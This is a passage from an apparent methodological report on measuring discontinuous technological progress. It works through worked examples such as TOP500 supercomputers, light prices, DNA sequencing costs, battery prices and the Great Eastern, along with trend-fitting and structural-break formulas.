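The standing series has a burst of new records just before the Eiffel Tower, which makes the Washington Monument unremarkable. Between St Nikolai in 1874 and the Washington Monument in 1884, the standing record rose by 22 metres, or 2.2 metres a year. At that rate, the Eiffel Tower's extra 131 metres would have taken 59 years, 54 more than the five that passed.

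The all-time record is the better measure of what builders had learned to do, because a spire that later burned or collapsed had still been built. The series of tallest standing structures shows a large discontinuity at Rouen Cathedral, even though it was less than 4 metres taller than St Nikolai and shorter than several older structures. The figure of 10,000 years also deserves little weight, because it comes from a rate averaged over millennia in which people rarely tried to beat the record. The Eiffel Tower was clearly a leap, since it was 77 per cent taller than anything before it and exceeds the ten-year threshold in both series. The claim that the Washington Monument was a leap depends entirely on which series is used.

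Missing records matter less for the earliest jumps. AI Impacts assumes that its list of ancient structures is incomplete, but it measured the jumps because the large ones seemed unlikely to depend on which earlier structures it knew about. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, was so much taller than any known earlier structure that adding another mound to the list would make little difference.

### Supercomputers missing from the list

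Modern records can have gaps as serious as medieval ones. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's most powerful supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations, a test called High Performance Linpack. Owners run the test themselves and decide whether to submit the result, so the list can leave out powerful machines.

The latest TOP500 list appeared in November 2026. The Chinese machine LineShine is first with 2.198 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). The American machines El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora follow, and Germany's JUPITER Booster is fifth with exactly 1 exaflop. According to TOP500 (2026), the top ten had not changed since June, and only 27 systems were new, the fewest ever. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 163 American and 18 Chinese systems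 on the list.

The Chinese count is a poor measure of how many fast computers China has. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports that China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, after the United States restricted trade with some Chinese supercomputing organisations. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are known from scientific papers but never appeared on the list. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, has said that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit. Some American centres also stay off the list, including the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*.

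The TOP500 list is not a complete record of supercomputers, so the first machine on it to reach a milestone is not always the first in the world to do so. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) reports that JUPITER Booster is the first exascale system (one capable of at least one exaflop) on the list from outside the United States. But insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) adds that China was already known to have several machines of that class.

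Dates are unreliable for the same reason. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine first appeared on the list in June 2026, at number one. The record stays too low until a missing machine's owner submits a result, and then the progress appears all at once. The analyst Addison Snell told Reuters that China's decision to disclose LineShine surprised him more than the machine's speed did.

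LineShine still produced no discontinuity. It beat El Capitan's record of 1.809 exaflops by about 21 per cent, seven months after El Capitan set it. That would put LineShine ten years ahead of trend only if the record had been growing by less than 2 per cent a year. El Capitan's operators had raised the record from 1.742 exaflops, the figure TOP500 listed in June 2025, to 1.809 five months later by repeating the test on the same machine. That increase alone was nearly 4 per cent.

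The list is safest to use as a minimum, because the fastest machine in the world is at least as fast as the fastest one listed, just as the largest ship in the world was at least as large as the Royal Navy's largest. Machines known from other sources can go into a second version of the series, each with a grade for the strength of its evidence. Public rankings of AI models need the same treatment, since companies may have stronger unreleased models.

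Missing entries can distort the past trend as well as the record. The list covers especially few of the huge chip clusters that companies use to train AI, so Pilz, Sanders and colleagues built their own dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. They found that the performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. A series made up mainly of government and university machines would understate past growth, and an ordinary company machine added later could look like a sudden jump.

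Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. It contains several systems from 2017 and 2018 that are well above the later trend. They could not tell whether the plateau that followed was real, with these systems remaining the largest until 2021, or whether the dataset is missing bigger machines from those years. They began their trend in 2019 because their earlier data were too limited.

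## Keeping the unit constant and joining separate series

A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same amount of energy now as it was in 1956, so a fall in its price means that electricity has become cheaper. Television screens, however, have become larger, sharper and flatter since then, so the price of a television can stay level for years while buyers get a much better set.

A series needs a unit that means the same thing for old and new versions of a technology. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast costs for 53 technologies and chose cost per unit partly because they could compare it across all of them. Their coal series gives the price, at each date, of the coal that a modern American power plant would have to burn to produce a kilowatt-hour. Real power plants have become more efficient, but the series assumes the same modern plant throughout,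 so it tracks only the price of coal.

Money is also a unit, and inflation changes its value. A watt of solar panel capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a 312-fold fall in nominal terms. Prices in general rose about 7.5-fold over that period, so the 1956 price was about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and the real fall was about 2,330-fold. Adjusting for inflation raises the average yearly fall from 9.6 to 12.7 per cent. If a researcher adjusts only some of the prices in a series, or uses different base years, a false step appears where the differently adjusted prices meet.

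### Adjusting for quality

Statisticians who compile consumer price indexes constantly have to compare the prices of products that differ in quality. Kokoski (1993), in *Quality adjustment of price indexes*, gives the example of a manufacturer that replaces a microwave oven with a larger and more expensive one. The statisticians should subtract the value of the extra capacity from the price increase, but they have to estimate that value.

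The matched-models method compares the price of the same model at successive dates. It works until shops stop selling that model. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, explain that the US consumer price index then compares the prices of the old and new items in the same month and treats the whole price difference as a difference in quality. If the new item gives better value for money, the index does not record that gain.

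Another method is hedonic regression, the calculation behind the hedonic indexes described earlier. BLS, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives its general form as

ln P = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + e

Here P is the price, each X is a feature, each β measures how much that feature changes the price, and e is the part of the price that the features do not explain. For men's shirts, the features might be sleeve length and fabric. If a larger television screen had a coefficient of 0.22, it would raise the price by about 25 per cent, since exp(0.22) ≈ 1.25.

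Suppose a shop sells one television at a time and, in a regression on the wider market, a 40-inch screen adds 25 per cent to the price of a 30-inch set and a sharper picture adds 20 per cent.

| Year | Television on sale | Shop price | Matched models | Hedonic adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30-inch, ordinary picture | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| 2011 | The same | $380 | $380 | $380 |
| 2012 | 40-inch, ordinary picture | $450 | $380 | $360 |
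| 2013 | 40-inch, sharper picture | $510 | $380 | $340 |
| 2014 | The same | $480 | $358 | $320 |

The shop price rises by a fifth, while the hedonic price falls by a fifth. The matched-model price does not include the falls of 2012 and 2013 because both came with a new model. Leaving out such falls is a serious weakness for research on sudden progress, since a sudden advance usually comes with a new model.

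Official indexes also tend to add new products late, which can hide early falls in price. According to Bresnahan and Gordon, the US index had no cars until 1935 and no video recorders until 1987, about ten years after video recorders began selling in volume. They cite research by Daniel Raff and Manuel Trajtenberg which found that the real, quality-adjusted price of American cars fell by about 5 per cent a year between 1906 and 1940, and fastest in the first decade.

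Hedonic regression can only value features that somebody recorded. Buyers care more about a car's handling than its weight, but weight is easier to record. The method also understates the value of a product that has no close substitute.

The US quality-adjusted price index for televisions has fallen by 98 per cent since 2000. Economist Writing Every Day's *¡Hedonic Frijoles! …And Televisions!* points out that this would turn a $1,000 set into a $20 one, which no shop sells. The index estimates the price of a television of fixed quality, so it is a better guide to technical progress than shop prices if the values assigned to features are right. But BLS began using regression to estimate and deduct the value of improvements to televisions only in January 1999, so a faster fall in the index after that date could be due to the new method.

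### The price of light

In the mid-1990s, the economist William Nordhaus compared candles with light bulbs by the price of a lumen-hour of light, so he didn't have to value their features one by one. The lumen is a unit of light output (a candle gives off about 13), and a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour.

He measured the oldest light sources himself. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 9 kilograms of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded its brightness with a Minolta light meter. He then filled a Roman oil lamp with sesame oil, and an eggcupful burned all day with a brighter, steadier flame. Because he could measure ancient and modern lamps in the same unit, he did not have to rely on ancient claims about brightness.

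The price of light is the price of a lamp's fuel divided by the amount of light that fuel produces. If a litre of oil costs $2 and produces 4,000 lumen-hours, the light costs 0.05 cents per lumen-hour. Kestenbaum and Goldstein report in *The History of Light in 6 Minutes and 47 Seconds* that Nordhaus tracked down economic data from Babylon for ancient fuel costs.

HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives his figures for efficiency. A sesame-oil lamp produced 0.06 lumens per watt, an early gas lamp 0.25, an 1883 electric bulb 2.6, and a 1992 compact fluorescent bulb 68.

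A conventional index would track the prices of the things people bought to make light. *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) reports that on this basis the price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992. Bresnahan and Gordon report that the price of a lumen-hour, without adjusting for inflation, fell to one three-hundredth of its 1800 level. The two measures therefore ended up differing by a factor of 900 to 1,500, but the gap grew by only about 3.6 per cent a year, which would be easy to overlook in a short series.

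The fall looks even larger when measured in hours of work. According to the BBC, 60 hours of gathering and chopping wood produced as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. In the early 1990s, 60 hours' pay bought 52 years of light from such a bulb, about 500,000 times as much.

At least part of the compact fluorescent bulb's apparent discontinuity in these figures comes from comparing an ordinary bulb in 1990 with a fluorescent one in 1992, although compact fluorescents had been on sale since the early 1980s. Sixty hours' pay bought about five months of light in 1920 and ten years of light in 1990, growth of roughly 4.6 per cent a year. By 1992 it bought 52 years of light. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 36 years instead of two, so the new bulb appears to be 34 years ahead of trend.

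A lumen-hour is a constant unit, but it leaves out things people value. A wood fire also cooks food and keeps people warm, so counting all the wood as a lighting cost makes ancient light look too expensive. On the other hand, lumen-hours don't measure the cleanliness and safety of electric bulbs, or the time people save by not trimming wicks.

Generalising from light to other goods is also risky. Nordhaus used light to argue that real wages grew far more between 1800 and 1992 than the 13-fold increase shown in official statistics. His own estimates were 40-fold and 190-fold. Bresnahan and Gordon cite the economist Charles Hulten's calculation that the higher estimate implies an American income per person of $90 a year in 1800, in 1991 dollars, a figure they find hard to believe.

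### From manual calculation to computers

No single test suits both a clerk with a pencil and a modern computer, so Nordhaus (2007) joined several measures in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. He assigned a value of 1 to the speed of manual calculation, defined as adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying them in 80. He compared early machines by how fast they could add. For machines built between about the Second World War and 1975, he used a formula that also covered other abilities, and for later ones, benchmark tests of more demanding tasks.

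The series shows slow progress until about 1945 and very rapid progress afterwards. The measure changes at about the same time, so joining the data could have caused this break. But addition times, which are available from 1900 to 1978, improved at almost the same rate as the joined series over that period. The break therefore seems to be real, although Nordhaus warns of large errors in the data from before 1945.

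He also tested the whole chain of joined series directly by having a personal computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as manual calculation, compared with 410 billion estimated from the chain. The two figures are very close for such a long chain, but the test covered only arithmetic.

Two measures can rank machines in nearly the same order and still give different rates of progress. On 30 personal computers tested within 11 months, two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.96 (on logarithmic scales), yet one showed improvement of 38 per cent a year and the other 24 per cent. A high correlation is therefore not enough to justify joining two series, and the same problem arises when linking old AI benchmarks to new ones.

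### How a bad join creates a jump

Suppose one source gives the cost of buying and installing a water filter. The cost falls by $2 a year, from $120 in 2000 to $100 in 2010, when the source ends. A second source gives the cost of the filter alone, which is $49 in 2011 and $48 in 2012. If a researcher joins the two series, the cost appears to fall by $51 in one year. At the earlier rate, that fall would have taken 25.5 years, so the 2011 filter looks 24.5 years ahead of trend even though only the source has changed.

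If the second source also gives $50 for 2010, the researcher can see the mismatch and correct it in two ways. Doubling the second source's figures gives $98 for 2011, while adding $50 for installation gives $99. The researcher needs a second overlapping year to tell which is right. The first source gives $102 for 2009, so the second will give $51 if the filter is always half the total cost, or $52 if installation always costs $50.

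A join can also hide a real jump. If the sources do not overlap and the researcher scales the second to continue the old trend, any sudden progress in 2011 disappears. Both errors can occur within one source if its definitions change, as the rules for measuring a ship's tonnage did.

### DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) maintained one of the best-known graphs of falling costs in science. It covers the sequencing centres that the institute funded, and its steepest section begins exactly where two series are joined.

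The graph includes labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the cost of sequencing machines, spread over three years. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* lists what the graph leaves out, including quality control, technology development, and the work of assembling and interpreting the sequence. The cost per genome is therefore much less than the full cost of a research project.

It is also an estimate. The centres reported what they spent to read a megabase, or a million letters of DNA, from any organism. The institute then calculated

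cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

A human genome has about 3,000 megabases. Coverage is the average number of times sequencing machines read each part of it. Machines that read DNA in shorter pieces need higher coverage, because short pieces are harder to put together.

*The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives sequencing costs for two generations of technology. Until October 2007, the figures came from Sanger sequencing, the method used for the Human Genome Project. From January 2008, they came from newer machines that read shorter pieces of DNA far more cheaply.

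| Date | Cost per megabase | Assumed coverage | Cost per genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | $397.09 | 6 | $7.15 million |
| January 2008 | $102.13 | 10 | $3.06 million |
| April 2008 | $15.03 | 30 | $1.35 million |

The cost of sequencing DNA fell 26-fold per megabase in six months but only fivefold per genome, because the new machines had to read each part five times as often. Before the change, both costs had been falling by about 35 per cent a year. The April 2008 cost was therefore about seven years ahead of trend per megabase but only about three and a half years ahead per genome. The cost per genome is the better measure here, since a megabase read in short pieces is less useful than one read in long pieces.

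The new machines made sequencing much cheaper, but the timing of the fall on the graph depends partly on how the graph was made. Centres had been reporting since 2005 which machines they used, and the institute often collected data on new types before they entered production. These data did not affect the graph until January 2008, so any savings the new machines had already achieved appeared all at once. The institute still collected some Sanger data after the switch, and its archive holds the old progress reports, so a researcher may be able to check the join using years when both sequencing methods were in use.

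Costs kept falling quickly after the join, and by April 2010 the cost per genome was about ten years ahead of the old trend. This looks more like a period of faster progress than a single leap.

The quality of the product also changed. For Sanger sequencing, the institute counted only letters with an error probability of 1 per cent or less. The new machines had no single accepted standard, so the institute relied on manufacturers' scores that the centres considered at least equivalent to the Sanger threshold. The later estimates also assume that a finished human genome already exists to guide the assembly, so Wetterstrand and LoTempio say the "$1000 genome" is really a "$1000 alignment".

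Their own table contains a false jump in the cost per genome, from $1,245 in October 2015 to $4,046 in May 2016, although the cost per megabase fell slightly. The figures for July and October 2015 appear again under August and November 2016, and the later values seem to be three reports late. Readers can find the mistake by multiplying each cost per megabase by 90,000 (3,000 megabases at 30-fold coverage).

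The series ended in May 2022, at about $0.006 per megabase or roughly $540 per genome. The final points deserve little weight because the centres had almost stopped sequencing by then. They produced about 2 million megabases in each of the last two quarters, compared with 1.6 billion in the quarter to February 2020. Wetterstrand and LoTempio think a single series is unlikely to replace this one, because laboratories now combine machines whose results differ in price and usefulness.

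### Lithium-ion batteries

For lithium-ion batteries, the problem is too many sources. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, found 25 price series for battery cells, with yearly price falls ranging from 4.8 to 23 per cent.

The past rate of price decline used for comparison could decide whether a new battery counts as a discontinuity. If a new cell halves the price within a year, it is 13 years ahead of trend when prices had been falling by 4.8 per cent a year, but less than two years ahead when they had been falling by 23 per cent.

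Ziegler and Trancik traced each series as close to its original source as they could, and excluded those that clearly came from others in the collection. They converted the rest to 2018 dollars per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity. They kept single cells separate from complete battery packs, and made one representative series for cylindrical cells and another for cells of all shapes. Where suitable series overlapped, they averaged them. They used single-year prices only as a check, partly because researchers who buy a few cells pay far more than large customers.

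Even a careful average may rest on fewer independent sources than it seems to, because many of the figures come from industry consultants, who may have copied one another or used the same government data. The intended use of a battery matters too. A series that switched from laptop to car batteries between 2012 and 2015 could show a false jump, because in Japanese data the price of cells for cars fell much faster in those years than most other series did.

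The representative price per kilowatt-hour fell by about 13 per cent a year between 1992 and 2016. But cells also became smaller for the energy they held, which is valuable in a phone or a car. Ziegler and Trancik therefore calculated a second price:

price per unit of service = (price ÷ energy capacity) × (1 ÷ energy density)

Energy density is the energy stored per litre. The formula gives a 10 per cent rise in density the same weight as a 10 per cent rise in the capacity that the same money buys. The researchers had no survey of buyers to support this weighting and call it a first attempt.

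| Measure, 1992 to 2016 | All cells | Cylindrical cells |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in price per kilowatt-hour | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Yearly fall, counting energy density | 17.1% | 17.4% |
| Fall in price per kilowatt-hour for each doubling of cumulative market size | 20.4% | 24.0% |
| Fall for each doubling, counting energy density | 26.6% | 30.9% |

Over 24 years, a fall of 13.1 per cent a year makes a battery 29 times cheaper, and a fall of 17.1 per cent a year makes it 90 times cheaper. The higher rate is more appropriate for portable devices. Size matters less for a battery that stores power for the electricity grid, so the price per kilowatt-hour is the better measure there.

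Ziegler and Trancik tracked energy density using the 98th percentile of each year's cells. They rejected each year's maximum for giving too much weight to individual data points, and a running maximum for giving too much weight to individual years. The 98th percentile makes sense for estimating a long-run rate, but it could miss a real jump by one exceptional cell. They also paired this near-best density with an average price because they lacked the sales data to calculate an average density.

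### A checklist for joining series

Before joining two series, a researcher should check four things.

- Overlapping years: both sources should cover at least two of the same years, and preferably more. If the ratio or the difference between them is stable, use it to convert one to the other. If neither is, keep the series apart.
- Scope of cost: both should include the same items, such as installation, overheads and taxes, and refer to the same stage of production. Convert both to the same currency and the same year's prices. Exchange rates can create steps of their own, since a move from 100 to 80 yen per dollar raises the dollar price of a Japanese battery by 25 per cent even if its price in yen stays the same.
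- Quality: a unit from one source should do the same job as a unit from the other. If it doesn't, the researcher should state the adjustment and the reason for it. Where nobody can make one, as with the medieval book prices, the series can support only weak conclusions.
- A visible mark: the graph and the table should both show where the source or method changes, and the original figures should be available. Nordhaus shared his computing workbook with Coyle and Hampton (2023), who used it in later research on the price of computing.

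If a suspected jump falls where two series are joined, the researcher should look for one source that covers the years on both sides, even if it is less precise than the others. Without one, the size of the jump is unknown, and it is safer to leave a gap in the series and calculate jumps only within each part.

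## Calculating the size of a jump

The size of a jump, in years of progress at past rates, depends on whether the past trend is linear or exponential. For a linear trend, the formula is

jump = (new value − last value) / past yearly gain − years elapsed

For an exponential trend, it is

jump = ln(new value / last value) / past growth rate − years elapsed

The past yearly gain is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them. The past growth rate is ln(last value / first value) divided by the same number of years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

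AI Impacts illustrates the linear case with a metric that was at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development then raised it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

The exponential formula gives a different answer for the same data. Suppose the metric had taken 50 years to rise from 500 to 600. That is two units a year, or growth of 0.36 per cent a year. Going from 600 to 800 at that growth rate takes 79 years, so the jump is 74 years. For a rising metric, the exponential formula always gives the smaller jump, because exponential growth adds more units each year as the total rises. It always gives the larger jump when the metric is falling, as a price might.

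### Choosing the past trend

Both formulas need a past rate, which depends on the shape of the trend and the year it starts. AI Impacts left these choices to the researcher's judgement, within a few rules. The researcher uses a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow another shape, and does not search for a better-fitting curve. If the data don't curve upwards, the researcher uses a linear trend. In ambiguous cases the researcher leans towards exponential, which is the cautious choice for a rising metric but not for a falling one.

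The researcher also moves the starting year once a faster trend is established. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, the researcher might compare a value from 1992 with linear growth since 1967 instead of exponential growth since 1900.

AI Impacts calculates the rate of progress from the first and last points of the chosen period, instead of fitting a line to all the points. It measures each gain from the previous record, not from the trend line. Suppose a record rises by 2 units a year from 100 in 2000 to 138 in 2019, jumps to 160 in 2020 and reaches 162 in 2021. The 2020 and 2021 values are both ten years ahead of the line through the points up to 2019. But the 2021 value is only the usual 2 units above the 2020 record, so it doesn't count as a jump.

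An error in either end point directly changes a rate calculated from those two points alone. A fitted line uses the whole series, so the other figures dilute the effect of a single bad one.

### The *Great Eastern*

The steamship *Great Eastern*, which the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built with John Scott Russell, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship when it entered the water in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) calculates its tonnage by Builder's Old Measurement, a rule that the English used from about 1650 to 1849 to estimate how much cargo a ship could carry:

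tonnage = (length − 3/5 × beam) × beam × (beam / 2) ÷ 94

The beam is the ship's width, and both measurements are in feet. The *Great Eastern* was 692 feet long and 82 feet wide, which gives 22,990 tons.

AI Impacts compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest ships of the line, the heavily armed vessels that fought in the line of battle. The series starts with the *Sovereign of the Seas*, at 1,522 tons in 1637. The last record before the *Great Eastern* belonged to the *Marlborough*, at 3,853 tons in 1855. The past growth rate and the jump are therefore

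growth rate = ln(3,853 / 1,522) ÷ 218 = 0.00426, or 0.426 per cent a year

jump = ln(22,990 / 3,853) ÷ 0.00426 − 3 ≈ 416 years

AI Impacts' table of naval jumps leaves out the *Marlborough*, which was only slightly ahead of trend. The largest earlier ship in that table is the *Duke of Wellington*, at 3,759 tons in 1852, and measuring from it instead would give a jump of about 425 years.

The navy's record can stand in for the missing world record because it limits how fast the world record can have grown. The world's largest ship in 1855, the passenger liner *Persia*, was 3,996 tons, only 4 per cent larger than the *Marlborough*. The world record in 1637 was at least the navy's 1,522 tons, so it grew by at most ln(3,996 / 1,522) ÷ 218, or 0.443 per cent a year. Even at that rate, the *Great Eastern* was 392 years ahead of the trend. A ship larger than the *Persia* could have appeared between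 1855 and 1858 and accounted for part of the gain, but AI Impacts knew of none.

A more serious worry is that the tonnage rule might exaggerate the size of a new design. The rule dates from the age of sail and uses half the beam in place of the ship's depth, while steamships were longer for their width and gave up much of their space to engines and boilers. AI Impacts repeated the calculation with displacement, the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. The *Great Eastern* displaced 32,160 tons, compared with 5,829 for the *Duke of Wellington*, a jump of 407 years. Displacement doesn't depend on the tonnage rule, so the rule can't have created the jump.

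This check doesn't make the exact number reliable. Both naval series come from a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts only spot-checked, and some of the displacements are estimates. The table lists the *Warrior*, an iron-hulled warship of 1860, at 6,039 tons, while the tonnage formula gives about 6,890 from the ship's overall length. Using the formula's figure would increase the *Warrior*'s jump from 77 years to 106, making it a large discontinuity instead of a moderate one. An error of the same proportion in the *Great Eastern*'s tonnage would change its jump by about 31 years, which is small compared with the total of 416.

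### Why a hyperbola caps the jump

The choice of trend makes a much larger difference than errors in the tonnage. AI Impacts found that a hyperbola fits the naval data well:

tonnage = [1 / (c × year + d)]^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants. On this curve, 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869. Tonnage grows without limit as that date approaches, so the trend predicts a ship of any size by 1869, eleven years after the *Great Eastern*. Even a ship of a billion tons in 1858 would therefore have been only eleven years ahead of the trend.

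The next table compares four possible trends.

| Past trend | Tonnage expected in 1858 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Linear since 1637 | 3,885 | 1,787 |
| Exponential since 1637 | 3,903 | 416 |
| Exponential since 1832 | 4,037 | 112 |
| Hyperbolic since 1637 | 4,167 | 11 |

The four trends give nearly the same expected ship size for 1858, and the *Great Eastern* was at least 5.5 times the expected size on all of them. The jumps still range from 11 to 1,787 years because the trends would have reached 22,990 tons, which is far outside the range of the data, at very different times. The ratio of the actual value to the expected value is therefore worth reporting along with the jump in years.

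The trend since 1832 is the harshest reasonable test among the exponential ones, because no other starting ship gives faster growth up to the *Marlborough*. It still leaves a jump of more than a century. (Ending that trend with the *Persia* instead would reduce it to 99 years.)

Eleven of the 23 naval ships with at least two predecessors were ten or more years ahead of the usual linear and exponential trends. When nearly half the points are discontinuities, the trend is probably wrong. A hyperbolic trend removes all of these jumps, and AI Impacts thinks that the growth of warships may have been closer to hyperbolic for a time. But that growth can't have continued, because the hyperbola reaches infinite size in 1869. No ship exceeded even the *Great Eastern*'s gross tonnage, a later measure of internal volume, until 1901.

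A researcher can test whether a discontinuity in any series is robust by recalculating it with other plausible trend shapes and starting years, then comparing the new gain with earlier ones. Before 1858, no naval record had beaten the previous one by more than 21 per cent. The *Great Eastern* beat the *Marlborough* by almost 500 per cent, so the irregularity of the earlier series can't explain the jump.

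### Years until somebody catches up

Nuño Sempere calculated the jump for the same ship differently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. The *Great Eastern* was 211 metres long, and no ship was longer until 1899, so Sempere puts the discontinuity at about 40 years.

This method needs no past trend, so it avoids the argument about which curve to fit. But it can't give a result until somebody breaks the record, and that depends partly on whether anyone wants to break it. The *Great Eastern* was a financial failure. Its first voyage to America took in $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000, which gave rivals little reason to build a bigger ship. A long wait may therefore mean that an invention was far ahead of its time or that few people wanted another one. The two methods also measure different things, so a jump of 40 years by one does not contradict a jump of 416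 years by the other.

### Travel around the world

Sempere also collected record times for travelling around the world, and calculated the size of each jump in two ways. The first uses the time itself and assumes that the record falls by the same number of days every year. The second uses the logarithm of the time, so halving the record always counts as the same amount of progress.

| Year | Change | Time saved | Years ahead, raw time | Years ahead, logarithm |
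|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | Later voyages after the first two expeditions | 237 days | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Liners and trains instead of big expeditions | 525 days | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Aircraft | 13 days | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight | 31 hours | 1 | 27.5 |

The figures for 1870 imply that the record fell from about 600 days to about 80. Measured in days, the record had been falling by 0.69 days a year, so a fall of 525 days would have taken 761 years at that rate. About 21 years had passed since the previous record, which leaves a jump of 740 years. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the record had been improving by 0.00144 a year and now improved by 2.9, which means that the time halved almost three times. That would have taken about 2,007 years at the old rate, and subtracting the same 21 years leaves a jump of 1,986 years.

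Gagarin's flight shows the same kind of cap as the hyperbola. The previous record was about 33 hours, and it had been falling by 6.1 hours a year. A linear trend would have reached zero in little more than five years. Four of those years had already passed when Gagarin flew, so no flight, however fast, could have been more than about a year and a half ahead of the trend.

A trend fitted to the logarithm is the better choice here. It never predicts a negative time and, unlike a linear trend, gives the same jump whether one measures the trip's duration or its average speed.

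Sempere has little confidence in the figures of 740 and 1,986 years, because the data are good only from 1870 to 1961. He is most confident in the 1931 jump, which is moderate by either calculation. The earlier rates are also a doubtful guide to technical progress, since explorers on long expeditions usually had aims other than speed. The 1870 traveller clearly went round the world far faster than anyone before, but the size of the jump in years depends more on how slowly the record had been improving until then.

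### Comparing a jump with normal variation

A jump in years does not show whether the result was unusual for that technology. Some technologies improve by nearly the same percentage every year, while others do nothing for several years and then improve a lot. Farmer and Lafond offer a way to allow for this. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

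Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in yₜ, which is negative when the cost is falling. The noise, nₜ, is a random amount that differs each year, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K.

In this model, a lucky year has a permanent effect, which somewhat supports AI Impacts' use of end points. The average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the points in between make no difference. A fitted line suits data in which each deviation is a temporary error and the next value returns to the line.

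To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond add τ years of average change to the latest value. If they estimated the average from m past yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error is

K² (τ + τ² / m)

The first term, τ, comes from the noise that builds up over the years of the forecast. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift, and it grows with the length of the forecast and shrinks with the amount of data. The square root of the whole expression is the standard deviation of the forecast error, or roughly how far off a forecast normally is.

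Two hypothetical products, a paint and a sensor, illustrate the effect. Both prices have fallen by about 5 per cent a year for 16 years (μ = −0.05 and m = 16), the paint's steadily (K = 0.02) and the sensor's erratically (K = 0.20). In each row of the table, a new version is ten years ahead of trend, so the logarithm of its price is 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 below the forecast.

| Product | Years since last price (τ) | Normal forecast error | Jump divided by normal error |
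|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 1 | 0.021 | 24 |
| Sensor | 1 | 0.21 | 2.4 |
| Paint | 10 | 0.081 | 6.2 |
| Sensor | 10 | 0.81 | 0.6 |

All four are moderate discontinuities of exactly the same size by AI Impacts' formula. But chance could hardly have produced the sudden fall in the price of paint, whereas the sensor's price after a ten-year gap is well within the normal range. The sensor's fall in a single year is a borderline case. K is itself an estimate, so this fall should be compared with Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in K. With 16 yearly changes, a price as far below the forecast as the sensor's would occur by chance about once in 70 years, so someone who searched a hundred such prices would probably find at least one.

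Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates. They based each forecast on only the five most recent yearly changes and compared it with what happened up to 20 years later. Across 6,391 forecasts, the errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts. But the simple version of the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, probably because it ignores that good years tend to follow good years. The predicted errors matched the real ones once Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between successive years.

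A rough correction is to multiply the normal error by 1.4, the square root of two. The sensor's sudden fall is then only 1.7 times the corrected error, which would happen by chance about once in 20 years.

The test is also evidence about how common jumps are. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of "heavy tails", extreme changes that occur more often than they would under a normal distribution. They mention some clear changes in trend, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. This is fairly good evidence that costs seldom jump far from their past trend, but it covers a narrow range of technologies. Most of the 53 are chemicals, and Farmer and Lafond had dropped another 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement.

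The formula also fits yearly costs, which can rise or fall, better than it fits records. Where the data allow it, the noise should be estimated from each year's best value, including years without a new record. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of further work on such models.

### Structural-break tests

Economists have another set of tools for deciding whether a trend has changed. A structural break is a date at which the level or slope of a trend changes, and the oldest common test for one is the Chow test. The researcher fits one line to the whole series, then fits separate lines before and after the suspected date, and checks whether the two lines fit much better:

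F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] ÷ [S₂ / (n − 2k)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₂ is the sum around the two separate lines. There are n data points, and each line has k constants (two for a straight line). If 20 points give S₁ = 10 and S₂ = 6, then F = (4 / 2) ÷ (6 / 16) ≈ 5.3. This is above the usual threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level, about 3.6, so it looks like a break.

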